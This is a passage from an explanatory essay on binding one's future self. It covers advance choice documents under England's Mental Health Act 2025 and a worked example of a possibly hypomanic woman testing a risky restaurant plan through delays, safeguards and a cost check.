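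Parliament has passed changes that would give a person's earlier wishes more weight. The Mental Health Act 2025 introduces the advance choice document, a written statement of someone's decisions, wishes or feelings about a future admission, detention or treatment. The part of the Act titled *Help and information for patients* requires health bodies to arrange for people to learn about these documents, and to help people write one where they think that is appropriate. They must also consider the particular benefit to a person of writing one within a year of leaving hospital.

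The Royal College of Psychiatrists, in *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026), says that clinicians will have to consider the document, but that the Act doesn't create a statutory right to one, which a parliamentary committee had recommended. Advance refusals of medication will count for more. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, except in emergencies, doctors who want to override one will need a second doctor's certificate and a compelling reason, which essentially means that the patient has also refused every alternative.

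These changes do not appear to be in force yet. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act 2025* lists the few sections that started in February 2026, none of which concern advance choices. Mental Health Law Online's *Mental Health Act 2025 (Commencement No. 1) Regulations 2026* adds only two unrelated sections from April. The government is rewriting the official code of practice first, and The PSC was still inviting people to contribute in September (*Mental Health Act Code of Practice Lived Experience Advisory Groups*). Another law firm, Hempsons, thought in *The Mental Health Act 2025* that most changes were unlikely to take effect for about two years.

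Anyone can write down their wishes, but they should make sure that other people have a copy. Mental Health Law Online's *Re AB* summarises a 2025 case in which a person had not given their advance refusal of treatment to any health professional, and their family disputed its authenticity.

A treatment document wouldn't prevent Dana from borrowing. She could give her sister a lasting power of attorney over her finances, but her sister can't use it to overrule her while Dana can still make her own decisions. The law doesn't treat an unwise decision as proof that someone is unable to decide. Dana could be hypomanic and still legally capable of mortgaging the house, so practical barriers such as the second signature are more useful to her than a legal document.

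### When the earlier self is the mistaken one

Binding oneself assumes that the earlier judgement is the better one. A person might write a crisis plan while depressed, or under pressure from relatives who find her inconvenient. She might also use it to refuse a drug because of side effects that a newer version doesn't have. Elster later stressed that the people who write constitutions often bind others rather than themselves. A later self who sincerely disagrees can seem like one of those others.

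People who have been both ill and well have seen what followed from their decisions in each state, so they have some evidence about which one to trust. Tania Gergel and colleagues (2021) analysed survey answers from 565 people in Britain with bipolar disorder about documents that would ask doctors to treat them even if they objected at the time. Eighty-two per cent were in favour, and most of these said this was because their thinking became distorted when they were ill. The survey can't show that every such document would be wise, and 12 per cent rejected the idea.

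Dana has no such history, so she can't be nearly as confident about which of her selves is mistaken. But she doesn't need to be if the binding only makes her wait. Suppose a needless fortnight's delay would cost her 2,000 and signing when she shouldn't would cost 150,000. Waiting is then better on average if the chance that signing would be a mistake is more than about 1.3 per cent. So she can accept the delay even if she thinks the later Dana is probably right.

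The same argument doesn't support permanent commitments. If Dana promised never to open a restaurant, or refused all psychiatric drugs for life, she could lose years because of a mistake by her earlier self. She should give such a promise an expiry date, or name someone who can release her from it if certain facts change.

### Auditing Dana's plan

Dana closes the loan application and goes to bed. For the next two weeks she signs nothing and takes no stimulants. She tells her sister about both rules, so that someone else will notice if she breaks them.

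Dana should see a doctor before going any further if she has slept much less than usual for several days without feeling tired, especially if people who know her say that she is talking faster, spending more or losing her temper. A previous episode, or a parent or sibling with bipolar disorder, is a reason to go sooner. She should tell the doctor about every drug she takes and not stop a prescribed one without medical advice. If she hears voices, has hardly slept for several nights or holds alarming new beliefs, she needs help the same day. In England she can call 111 and choose the mental health option. If she is thinking of killing herself or anyone is in immediate danger, she or her sister should call 999. People in a manic episode often feel too well to ask for help, so Dana's sister shouldn't wait for her to agree that something is wrong.

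If the doctor finds nothing wrong and Dana is sleeping normally, she splits the plan into its parts, because she can accept some and reject others.

| Part of the plan | If it goes wrong | A version she could recover from |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the job | She may find similar work, perhaps at lower pay | Keep the job during the trial, or ask for unpaid leave |
| Borrowing 200,000 against the house | She may lose the house | Borrow only what a salary could repay if the restaurant closed |
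| Taking stimulants for double shifts | She may become dependent or ill, and judge everything else worse | Hire a second cook |

Dana removes the stimulants first, because they could damage every later check. Her estimate of 35,000 a year above her salary relied on her working double shifts, so she now has to pay someone else to work half of them. If a second cook costs 25,000 a year, her estimate falls to 10,000. Correcting for having picked the best-looking of thirty ventures lowers it to 6,000 below her salary. Adding the 8,000 for getting out of the office makes the venture 2,000 better than staying where she is, but now well behind both the bakery and a job with another employer.

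Next she works out how much she could afford to lose. Suppose she could spare 600 a month from a salary if the restaurant closed and left her with nothing to sell. At 7 per cent over twenty years, that would repay a loan of about 77,000. Borrowing 200,000 on the same terms would cost her 1,551 a month, so she could lose the house in an ordinary business failure. A smaller loan protects her more than another opinion would, because the restaurant's failure would then be expensive but would not ruin her.

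Dana then calls the landlord to confirm the rent, and finds out how many local restaurants have closed within three years. She and her sister each imagine that the restaurant has failed and write an account of how it happened. She gives the accountant the documents without her sales pitch, and asks someone who has had to close a restaurant what they noticed first. She has already written down which answers would make her abandon the plan, including a rent much higher than she assumed, or no way to open on a loan of 77,000.

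On these figures, Dana should drop the restaurant as she first planned it and look into the bakery and other jobs. She should ask why the bakery's owner is selling, and the bakery has to pass the same test of how much she can afford to borrow.

If she still wants the restaurant after a month of normal sleep, she can rent the kitchen for twelve weekends while keeping her job. Before the first weekend, she tells her sister the sales target and the rule that she will drop the plan unless she meets the target on at least six weekends.
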